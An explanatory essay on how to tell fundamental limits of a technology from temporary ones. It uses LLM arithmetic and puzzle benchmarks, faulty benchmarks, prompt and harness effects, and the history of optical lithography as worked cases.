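# Fundamental or temporary? How to judge and plan for the limits of a technology

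## What does it mean to call a limit fundamental?

Technological forecasting is the practice of estimating what machines and methods will be able to do, and by when. Much of it involves studying capability gaps, which are tasks that people want a technology to do but that it fails to do, or does too unreliably or too expensively. Some gaps are permanent, while others close within months after a larger budget or a small change of method. People tend to call the lasting ones "fundamental limits", but they use the phrase for different things, from mathematical theorems to shortages of money, and the forecast depends on which they mean.

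Arithmetic by large language models (LLMs) is a convenient case. LLMs, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict the next piece of a text. On 31 October 2026 Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave several leading models 220 long calculations. The sums used numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits, and the products used numbers with 2 to 20 digits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 exactly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 216 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 207. These three got every product right, and their only errors were in sums of 300-digit or 1,000-digit numbers.

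A sceptic can read this as proof that the models never really add, but only imitate addition well enough for sums of ordinary length and will always fail if the sum is long enough. An optimist can answer that a score of 217 out of 220, on sums that hardly anyone would attempt by hand, shows a small defect that the next round of training will remove. The scores fit both readings, so choosing between them requires knowing what causes the errors.

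### Where a capability gap comes from

A gap can have at least six causes, which differ in what would have to change before it closed.

A fundamental limit is a bound that no system of a stated class can pass. Some of these bounds are logical or mathematical. For example, no compression program can shorten every computer file and still restore each one exactly. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would have the same compressed version, and the program could not restore both. Other fundamental limits are physical, meaning they follow from the laws of nature. A telephone call from London to Sydney has to cover about 17,000 kilometres around the globe, and no signal can travel faster than light, so the delay is at least about 57 milliseconds each way, however good the cable.

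A limit of a design is narrower, because it holds only while particular components, methods or uses stay the same. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) gives the example of the vacuum tube, which did the switching in early computers. Nobody could ever have packed a million tubes into a square inch, but that limit stopped mattering to computers after engineers invented the transistor.

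An economic limit is a level of performance that engineers can reach but nobody will pay for at present prices. Carlini gives the example of landing people on the Moon. The US space agency NASA's funding grew tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four. Within another five years, NASA's share of federal spending had halved, and it never recovered. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. Physics had not changed since then, but nobody had walked there again when Carlini wrote, more than fifty years later.

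An engineering shortfall needs only more effort, resources or refinement. Early digital cameras took coarser pictures than film, and manufacturers closed the gap with more and better sensor elements that worked on the same principle. A measurement artefact is an apparent failure that the test itself produces. For example, a household that tests its new fibre connection from a laptop two floors away from the router will get a disappointing speed because the wireless link is slow, even though the fibre is fine.

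The categories overlap. The limit on vacuum tubes was entirely physical, but it still counts as a limit of a design because it applied to tubes, and the customer wanted a computer, which didn't have to use tubes.

### A limit on what?

Carlini illustrates this point with ways of trying to reach the Moon. Each taller tower gets a little closer, and a hot-air balloon goes much higher than a tower. Neither can reach the Moon, because a tower has to bear its own weight and a balloon rises only while there is air to float in. Rockets have reached it, so these are limits of towers and balloons, not of travel in general. Someone who knew only towers and balloons might calculate those limits correctly and still wrongly conclude that the Moon is out of reach.

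The word "fundamental" is therefore incomplete until one specifies a class of systems and what stays fixed. For example, conservation of energy prevents any electric bar heater, however improved, from giving out more heat than the electricity it consumes. A heat pump commonly delivers about three times as much heat as the electricity it uses, because it moves heat in from outdoors. The limit of one unit of heat per unit of electricity is fundamental for devices that only turn electricity into heat, but it does not apply to every device that warms a house.

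Critics often argue that LLMs are like the tower, with each new model getting closer to general intelligence but none ever reaching it. Carlini once believed this and no longer does. He points out that we can name the physical law that limits towers and balloons, whereas for LLMs people name a line they expect the models not to cross, and that line is an assumption. He asks anyone who holds such a view to commit to a line in advance. This is a fair reply to overconfident critics, but it does not establish that there is no limit. Carlini himself still expects something fundamental to get in the way of exponential growth, though he admits he has "no earthly idea" what. A limit on LLMs also wouldn't settle much about artificial intelligence in general, since other approaches might not share it, just as other aircraft don't share the balloon's limit.

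A forecaster should also separate three claims that people often confuse. "Never" is a claim about every possible system, and it takes a theorem or a law of nature to support it. "Not with this design" covers one class of systems, and it can be true even if the design is about to be replaced. "Not within the forecast period" is a claim about a schedule. It can be true even if no limit exists, because the work will take too long. It can also be false despite a real design limit, if a substitute arrives in time. Someone choosing software for the next two years needs only this last claim, and evidence for "never" may be irrelevant. Carlini treats LLMs' need for data this way. He grants that they need far more examples than a person does, but sets the matter aside because he does not expect the supply to run out within the few years he is forecasting.

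### How engineers build and test a language model

To say what class a claim about LLMs covers, one needs a rough idea of their parts. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it splits numbers in the same way. Most of the models examined in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) receive a long number as a sequence of fragments of up to three digits.

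The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from the tokens so far and passes the result to the next, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. Nearly all current LLMs use a network design called the transformer, which has a fixed number of layers, so easy and hard tokens pass through the same number.

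Training sets the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that govern what each layer does. The first and largest stage adjusts them step by step to make the network better at predicting a huge body of text. Much of the later training uses rewards. According to Carlini, the Chinese company DeepSeek made its model R1 by posing hard problems to an existing model and training it to do more of whatever had led to right answers and less of whatever had led to wrong ones. Scaling means increasing the computing power, the data or the size of the network.

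Models that have gone through this further training usually write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Each token takes one pass through the fixed stack of layers, so a thousand tokens of working give the model a thousand passes. Critics used to argue that a network with finite computation per token could never solve a problem that needs many steps. Carlini agrees that computation per token is finite, but replies that a model doesn't have to solve the problem in a single token.

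In a product or a test, the model runs inside a harness, which is software that supplies instructions, memory and retries. It may also offer tools, such as a calculator or a way to run programs. Tools have become the usual remedy for errors in arithmetic, and the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes research on the models' own arithmetic as increasingly overshadowed by them. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. A benchmark score reflects the model, the harness and the settings together, so changing any of them can change the score.

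### Why the long sum goes wrong

No law of logic or physics makes the sums come out wrong, since a cheap computer adds 1,000-digit numbers without error. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) makes the more general argument that if a human brain can perform a mental task, some physical system can perform it, using roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second by the usual estimate. For such tasks, the claim "never, by any machine" is already false. The argument does not show which design will perform them, or when.

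Some of the errors come from how the models were tested. Mohsenvand allowed each model 32,768 tokens for its working and answer, and 9 of Gemini's 13 failures were replies that reached that limit. Reasoning settings can also matter. When Kreitner and colleagues tested an older model, GPT-5, on 500 multiplications, it got 14.2% exactly right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning. Anyone who saw only the first figure would have reported an inability that mostly disappears at the higher setting. But test settings less easily explain the errors of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Their wrong replies finished well within the token limit and looked like the correct ones, but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits.

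A limit can also be economic. GPT-5 used about 21 tokens per multiplication on the minimal setting and about 8,700 on the maximal one. The more accurate maximal setting may be too expensive for a company that needs a million multiplications a day.

A failure that looks like a fundamental limit can come from how a model was designed or trained. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) examined why a very small model answered 43,992 when asked for 983 × 43, which is 42,269. The model got the single-digit multiplications and the zeros right but went wrong on the last line, where the prescribed format made it add all the partial products in one step, with no room to write down a running total. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two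 four-digit numbers without written working. Its accuracy stayed below 1%, as did that of a twelve-layer transformer. (A far larger model in earlier work they cite reached 95% and levelled off there.) When they changed the training objective so that the two-layer model also had to predict the running sum, it reached 99%, which suggests that a good part of the failure came from the training method rather than the transformer itself.

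Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, goes further and argues that the difficulty is not inherent in multiplication. Researchers had blamed the carries, which can link digits at opposite ends of a number. Wei laid the two numbers out as a grid of digit products, so that each step of long multiplication involved only neighbouring cells, and trained a network with 321 parameters to apply one local rule repeatedly. It learned on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits. Five other designs, including transformers, failed on the same grid because they could not repeat their learned step stably. Wei concludes that the difficulty depends jointly on the task, its representation and the architecture. One arithmetic task does not prove that other difficulties can be removed in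 the same way, but it shows how easily people can mistake a limit of their tools for a limit of the task.

Mohsenvand's remedy fits this account. He took a small model that could solve only 23 of the 220 problems and trained it to do one pencil-and-paper step at a time on an external sheet, reading only three cells at each step. Only 2,446 such views can occur, so he could check them all and prove that the model's steps stay exact at any length. The system then solved all 220 problems. Conventional software decides which cells the model reads next, so this is a different class of system, a network with an external memory and a fixed procedure. Of the three claims about long sums, "never" is false, and "not with this design" is false for at least one neighbouring design. It remains open whether a model that relies on chain of thought alone will ever be free of such slips, but this hardly matters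 to a user whose harness includes a calculator.

### Two costly mistakes

Mistaking a temporary limit for a fundamental one leads people to ignore coming advances. Erdil cites an influential 2013 economics paper in which Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules. That was a reasonable description of most software at the time, but within a decade neural networks that learn from examples had made it wrong about computers in general. Carlini admits to the same mistake. From about 2018 to 2021, he dismissed several generations of language models as toys with no practical use.

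The opposite mistake, treating a fundamental limit as temporary, wastes money and years on an approach that cannot succeed. It is easy to make with a young technology, whose limits nobody has mapped. *Computer scientist reviews frontier technologies to determine fundamental limits of computer scaling* (National Science Foundation, 2014) summarised a review by Igor Markov, who warned that fundamental limits, some of them unforeseen, tend to obstruct new and emerging technologies. He wanted engineers to understand those limits before promising a revolution, so that they could choose the right techniques. Economic limits can do the same damage. In the 1960s, some observers extrapolated from progress in spaceflight and wrongly predicted bases on the Moon and Mars, although no physical law ruled them out.

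The easiest way to guard against both mistakes is to check the measurement first, since a failure that exists only in the test needs no further explanation. If the failure is real, the forecaster can calculate whether physics forbids success and which terms of the calculation could change, then read the assumptions of any impossibility proof that people cite. If neither settles the question, the forecaster can turn to statistical evidence: how small errors add up over a long task, whether a performance curve is levelling off, and how earlier predictions of limits turned out, both for other technologies and for language models. These checks should come before estimating the probability that the gap will close within the period that matters, and before choosing a plan that would still work if the estimate is wrong.

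## Is the failure in the technology or in the test?

A test records what a system did on one occasion, with particular instructions, time and equipment. Forecasters want to know what the system can do, which may be more. Psychologists distinguish a subject's performance, which is what it does, from its competence, which is what it can do. They have long experience of the difference because they study babies and animals, who can't explain why they failed. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But in experiments, babies stared longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, apparently because they were surprised. They knew that things fall, and may have dropped their toys only because they had poor control of their hands.

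A better test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers don't start talking, but that might be because their vocal tracts can't produce speech. Researchers therefore tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He picked up some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, this was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

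Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, adapt the distinction to machines. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids the question of whether a machine "knows" anything. They complain that researchers mostly use the distinction to doubt that an LLM's success shows competence, but rarely to doubt that its failure shows a lack of it.

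### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

A single genuine success proves that a system can do a task under some conditions, but a failure shows only that it can't do the task under the conditions the tester chose.

A failure is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability only after testers have worked hard to help it succeed. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability. The test is clumsy, so a model with the ability would pass only 60% of the time, while a model without it would pass 2% of the time by luck. A pass raises the forecaster's probability to about 97%, but a failure lowers it only to about 29%. If the testers improve the test until a capable model would pass 95% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to about 5%.

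A pass can also mislead, because the answers may have been in the model's training data. If this would let an incapable model pass 30% of the time, a pass on the clumsy test raises the probability that the model is capable to only 67%.

Millière and Rathkopf describe several things that can hide a competence, including test demands unrelated to the ability being tested. They cite Hu and Frank, who tested language models' sensitivity to English grammar in two ways. One was to ask a model which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other was to compare the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences. Models often did better when judged by the probabilities, because a model can favour the correct sentence without being good at answering questions about grammar.

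Another cause of failure is too little computation, as with GPT-5's multiplications on the minimal reasoning setting. Two processes inside a network can also interfere with each other. Researchers found that a small network had learned a general method for a type of addition but kept making mistakes until further training removed the answers it had memorised earlier.

Comparisons with people add another problem, because the people and the models may not take the same test. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*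 uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the related bias of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

Firestone also looked for a machine failure that would persist under fair testing. He chose the task of judging whether two shapes are the same or different, which people find trivial. Kim and colleagues had trained nine image-recognition networks on this task, and all of them stayed at or near chance. Kim and colleagues attributed this to a fundamental inability of feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. Firestone considered several other explanations, such as poor eyesight and a restricted choice of answers, and rejected them. A year later, however, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reported that feedback might not be necessary for such visual reasoning.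 So even a failure that remains after a careful check of the test may be limited to particular networks or a particular way of training them.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known recent dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. The paper tested whether the reasoning of LLMs trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, known as reasoning models, carried over to harder problems. The answers to mathematics benchmarks may have leaked into the training data, so the researchers instead used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. A simulator checked every move.

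In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A third peg can hold disks temporarily. Before the largest disk can move, all the others have to move to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the minimum for n disks is 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

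In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty space, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary counterpart V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. They collected 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens.

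On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Beyond a size that varied by model, accuracy collapsed to near zero for both kinds. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but began to write less close to the point of collapse, although most had plenty of tokens left. This drop was largest for o3-mini. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same point. The researchers suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

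### The replies

Lawsen (2025) soon argued, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the findings mainly reflected the design of the experiments. He raised two easily checked objections, that long solutions risked exceeding the output limit and that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, also thought the puzzles simply grew until the models ran out of tokens. The forum post *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* calls this a classic blunder, in which evaluators overlook a mundane explanation in favour of the fancy hypothesis they set out to test.

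*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), another version of Lawsen's reply, allows 10 tokens per move in its appendix. At that rate, listing the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, which is over the output limit. No model could have passed at 13 disks. But the models were already failing at seven or eight disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens.

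The appendix also covers a more demanding case, in which a model has to rewrite the whole list of moves at every step of its reasoning. The number of tokens then grows with the square of the number of moves, to roughly 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)². On that assumption, 64,000 tokens are enough for six disks but not for seven, which is about where the models began to fail. Whether the token limit explains the collapse therefore depends on how much the models actually wrote.

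Shojaee and colleagues had found that most replies ended well below the limit. In a revised version, they added that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. They also tested whether chance caused the failures, since LLMs normally pick each token with some randomness. DeepSeek's R1 still collapsed at eight disks with the randomness switched off, compared with solving 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsing at nine with it on.

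Shojaee and colleagues conceded some of the criticism, and their revised version leaves out towers of more than 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs. River Crossing has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three people, so even a perfect reasoner would have scored zero. They replied that their main finding stood because the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

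### What survived the replication

In July 2025 a Spanish team repeated the two most disputed puzzles with a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). To test the idea that models cut corners on the Tower of Hanoi because the full answer would be too long, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. They ran ten trials with each number of disks from three to ten, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks up. They mostly made legal moves but kept going in circles.

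The River Crossing results were very different once the team used only puzzles that had a solution. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-seat boat. With four seats this is simple, because one pair can ferry the others over a pair at a time. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-seat boat, where very few sequences of moves work, so the number of pairs had been a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini also had little trouble with the two-seat boat, which can get at most three pairs across. The three-pair failure that Shojaee and colleagues relied on was therefore a weakness of the models they tested, and Gemini, a model from the same year, did not share it.

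Of the original findings, the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi held up best. It appeared in several models, well below the output limit, and persisted even when the task was split into small pieces. The drop in tokens also reappeared when Gemini worked alone, but not when two copies took turns, so it depends on the harness. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model implicitly recognises a hopeless case, but this is a guess. The failure on River Crossing above five pairs was a measurement artefact.

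The replication was small, with one model and ten attempts per case, and it did not retest the finding that supplying the method doesn't help. Still, it shows that the Hanoi failure was real for mid-2025 models working without tools. It does not show that the failure is fundamental, and a system that split the work among many small model calls has since solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle requiring more than a million moves.

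### Faulty tasks

Impossible or badly marked tasks also turn up in benchmarks that the whole industry uses. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Automatic tests check whether a model's fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

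That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A flawless programmer could therefore have lost up to 16 points, and observers might have mistaken a plateau somewhere above 80% for a limit on the models' ability. The true share of faulty problems may be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the ones that models usually solved. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores. The two errors can't be assumed to cancel out, because nobody knows the size of either well enough to correct for it.

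FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had similar trouble even though specialists wrote it. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which fixed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Hard benchmarks are especially prone to such errors because few people can check the answers, and when every model fails a problem, people naturally assume it is just difficult.

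### Prompts and harnesses

Even when the tasks are sound, the wording of the prompt can change the result. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Scaling seemed to have made models worse at these problems. Hakim suspected that the large models were making mistakes because their answers were too long. The problems were run again on seven models with instructions to keep answers short, for example under 50 words in mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by about 3 points. On two of the five benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of science, the large models overtook the small ones.

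The true effect is probably smaller. Hakim chose large models that were especially prone to long answers, and he calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound. He also chose the problems because large models had done badly on them, so almost any change of prompt might have helped the models solve a few more. Short answers gave no such benefit on BoolQ, a reading test that requires combining information from several sentences. More working had helped GPT-5 a great deal with its multiplications. No single setting is right for every task, so a tester who tries only one may be measuring how well that setting suits the model.

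The harness can matter even more than the prompt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the games, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text the model has to work with at each step.

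Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, so 62.7% is the figure to use when comparing Astra with its rivals. The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with software designed to suit it. Better handling of the model's context was enough to close nearly all of the gap to 100% on the same day, but someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that Astra couldn't solve more than a third of the benchmark.

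### What cheap additions are worth

A gain from a better prompt or a new tool is hard to compare with a gain from a bigger model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an addition such as a calculator raises the score of a model trained with an amount of computing C. We then estimate the amount of computing, C′, needed to train a model to reach the higher score without the addition. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the addition raised the score as much as using five times the computing for training would have.

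One example comes from school mathematics. A model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second version of it, trained to recognise correct solutions, picked the best. This beat a model with 175 billion parameters that gave its own answer directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so adding the checker improved results by more than a 26-fold increase in training computing. Training the checker took only about 0.05% as much computing as the original training, but each answer took around 200 times as much as one from the small model alone. The limit on using the system may therefore be economic rather than technical.

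Most of the additions in the survey had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20. Additional training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments of their own. When they assumed a simple relation between computing and scores, one estimate came out at 1.2 million, and they admit that some of their values are implausibly high. The gains are also often narrow. For example, a calculator can improve arithmetic as much as a huge amount of training would, but it doesn't help with translation.

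The survey describes the models of 2020 to 2023, and developers have since built several of its techniques into their products. Asking a current reasoning model to think step by step probably adds little, because it already does so. The survey's lesson for forecasting has lasted better than its techniques. If a bare model fails at something, someone may find a better way to use it that fixes the failure without a new generation of models. This can happen in weeks and on a small budget.

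### Does help count?

One can object that an ability doesn't belong to the model if it appears only with a lot of help. Shojaee and colleagues use this argument to defend their ban on tools. They compare the ban to a mathematics exam in which a student must integrate by hand. Software could do the integration, but the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. The researchers add that a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps may not use tools reliably either.

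The objection is sound if the forecast is about the model itself. Watching a model run a ready-made program is little evidence of whether its reasoning will carry over to new kinds of problem for which nobody has built a tool. But a company that wants to hand over a task next year will use the whole system, so the test should include whatever tools, memory and retries the system will have.

The kind of help also matters. A harness that breaks a puzzle into the right steps supplies part of the solution, unlike a longer token limit or an instruction to be brief, so some of the credit should go to the person who wrote the harness. In Mohsenvand's system for long sums, ordinary software decided where the model should look next, so the perfect score is no evidence that the model could have organised the work itself. A good test is to try the same help on tasks its designers have never seen. If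 it still works, it can reasonably count as part of a general system. If an expert has to prepare new help for every task, the gap is only partly closed, and the expert's time should be counted as part of what the system needs.

### A checklist

Before treating a failure as a fact about the technology, a forecaster should check five things.

1. Every task has a solution. For puzzles, a simple search program can confirm this, and it would have exposed the impossible River Crossing cases.
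2. The budget is adequate. Work out how many tokens a correct answer needs, allow several times as many, and count replies that hit the limit separately from wrong ones.
3. The answer key is correct. Ask specialists to recheck the tasks that every system fails, along with a sample of those that systems pass.
4. People have taken the same test, with the same instructions, practice, time and tools. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends matching the trials on both sides and recruiting a large group of participants.
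5. Several people have made serious attempts to get the system to succeed, using different prompts, settings and harnesses. They should confirm any improvement on fresh tasks, in case they have merely tuned the system to the test.

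## How is a physical limit calculated, and which of its terms can move?

Once a forecaster has confirmed that a failure is real, the next step is to find out whether physics forbids success. Engineers can often write an equation for a machine's best possible performance. The equation is usually sound, and the mistakes come from the numbers people put into it, because some are fixed by nature and others only reflect current practice.

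The method is therefore to write down the equation and ask what fixes each term. It may be a law of nature, such as the speed of light; a component, such as the best lens anyone can make; a user's requirement, such as the error a factory will tolerate; or habit, when people carry over a value from earlier designs without checking it. Only a law of nature gives a fundamental limit, and only for the systems the equation describes.

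### Printing circuits with light

Optical lithography is the process that prints circuits on computer chips. The manufacturer coats a disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. A machine called an aligner shines light through a mask, a template of the circuit, and a lens projects the pattern onto the resist. A developer then washes away the exposed parts, and the remaining pattern guides the next manufacturing step. One chip may need up to twenty rounds, each lined up precisely with the last.

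Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, so chipmakers want aligners that print the smallest possible features. Aligners printed features of 10 to 15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) in the late 1960s and well below one micron by the early 1990s. Experts had been confidently predicting the end of the technology since 1977. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) drew on interviews with more than a hundred people in the industry to examine why these predictions kept proving wrong.

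The experts had started from a standard equation of optics, the Rayleigh criterion:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

Resolution here means the size of the smallest feature, so a lower number is better. Light spreads out when it passes through a fine pattern, and longer wavelengths spread more. The lens has to collect this light to rebuild the pattern on the wafer. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and k₁ covers everything else, including the chemistry of the resist and the quality of the lens.

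In 1977 experts took k₁ to be about 1 and the largest practical aperture to be about 0.167. Aligners used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres, or 0.436 microns, which gives a resolution of 0.436 / 0.167, or about 2.6 microns. Experts thought the shortest usable wavelength was 240 nanometres, which gives a resolution of about 1.44 microns. X-rays and electron beams have far shorter wavelengths, so experts expected X-ray or electron-beam aligners to take over within the decade.

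### Where the 0.167 came from

A bigger aperture would have improved the resolution, but it also makes focusing harder. The image is sharp only within a thin layer above and below the surface of the wafer, and the thickness of that layer is the depth of focus:

depth of focus = k₂ × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

Here k₂ is 0.5. Because the aperture is squared, doubling it halves the size of the smallest feature but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. Chipmakers of the time wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution, to leave a margin for error. Setting the depth equal to three times the resolution gives:

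k₂ × wavelength / (numerical aperture)² = 3 × k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The wavelength cancels, and the largest acceptable aperture is k₂ / (3 × k₁), or 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.167. This figure depended on a factory requirement, the number 3, even though the figure looked like a fact about lenses.

Beliefs about optics also supported it. The leading aligners of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, and mirror systems with a numerical aperture above 0.167 were very difficult to build. Glass lenses could have higher apertures, but experts considered lens-making a mature science with little room for improvement.

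All of this changed within about ten years. Aligners with glass lenses appeared in 1978 and had won acceptance by 1980. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon then entered the industry and made a series of breakthroughs in lens design. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus only about equal to the resolution, which raised the acceptable aperture to 0.5. Better resists and tighter process control lowered k₁.

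| Term | Value assumed around 1980 | What fixed it | Value by the early 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 240 nm | light sources and lenses | 240 nm |
| Depth of focus ÷ resolution | 3 | chipmakers' requirement | about 1 |
| Numerical aperture | 0.167 | the ratio above, and mirror design | up to 0.50 |
| k₁ | 1.0 | resists and process control | 0.8 in production, 0.5 in research |

With an aperture of 0.5 and k₁ still at 1, light of 240 nanometres can print features of 0.48 microns. Lowering k₁ to 0.5 reduces that to 0.24 microns at the same wavelength, a sixth of the supposed limit of 1.44 microns. The larger aperture also reduces the depth of focus, from about 4.3 microns at the old limit to 0.48 microns for 0.48-micron features, so factories had to work with a ninth of the margin.

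Henderson's conclusion that it may be "fundamentally misleading" to believe that a technology's internal structure determines its limits goes further than her evidence supports. The Rayleigh criterion remained valid, and the forecasters failed because they treated three adjustable numbers as constants. She also chose a technology already famous for exceeding its predicted limits, so her study can't show how often such predictions fail. It does show how hard the error is to notice from within an industry. When she wrote, experts had settled on a new limit of around 0.20 microns and expected optical lithography to lose its leading role within three or four years.

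### When the terms run out

Chipmakers passed that limit too. By 2010, factories were already making chips with features of 45 nanometres, or 0.045 microns. Mordechai Rothschild of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wrote in *Optics & Photonics News* that year that, over the previous twenty years, the wavelength had fallen from 365 to 193 nanometres, k₁ had fallen from 0.7 to 0.27 and the aperture had risen from 0.5 to 1.35.

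The numerical aperture can't exceed the refractive index of the material between the lens and the wafer. This index measures how much a material slows light. For air it is about 1, so an aperture of 1.35 is impossible in air. Engineers raised the limit by filling the gap with water, which has an index of 1.44 at the wavelength used. This technique, immersion lithography, had seemed impractical a few years earlier. An aperture of 1.35 is already 94% of the maximum possible with water.

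The other term, k₁, also has a minimum. The simplest fine pattern is a set of parallel lines, and projecting it takes at least two beams that meet at an angle and interfere. The wider the angle, the closer together the lines, but the lens limits the angle. The smallest possible distance from one line to the next is the wavelength divided by twice the aperture. A feature is half that distance, so k₁ can't be less than 0.25. With water and light of 193 nanometres, the smallest possible feature is about 36 nanometres, and the best machines of 2010 printed features of 38 nanometres.

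This was a much better argument for a limit than the one made in 1977, because two of the three terms were now near limits set by the laws of optics. But the floor on k₁ applies only to a single exposure. Chipmakers can print one set of lines, then print or grow a second set in the gaps, which halves the spacing. Rothschild reports that this double patterning had already given an effective k₁ of 0.15, and its own floor is 0.125. It needs more steps for each layer, so it slows production and costs more. When it uses two exposures, any misalignment between them changes the size of the features.

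Some terms that could move in principle did not move in practice. From 1997 to 2003 the industry worked on light of 157 nanometres, which seemed the natural successor to 193. It developed lasers, lens materials and resists, then gave up because of problems with materials and the economics of growing the lens crystals. Liquids with a higher refractive index than water looked promising until about 2008, but the best transparent ones reached only about 1.65, too small a gain to justify the investment. Rothschild concluded that extending the latest success in a straight line is a poor way to forecast. A term-by-term analysis can show that a limit is not fundamental, but someone still has to find a way past it at an acceptable cost.

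*Limits of Lithography* (2001) found that none of the proposed replacements for optical lithography had succeeded, largely because improving the existing machines had always been cheaper than replacing them. The author expected a change only when improving optical machines further cost more than introducing a new technology.

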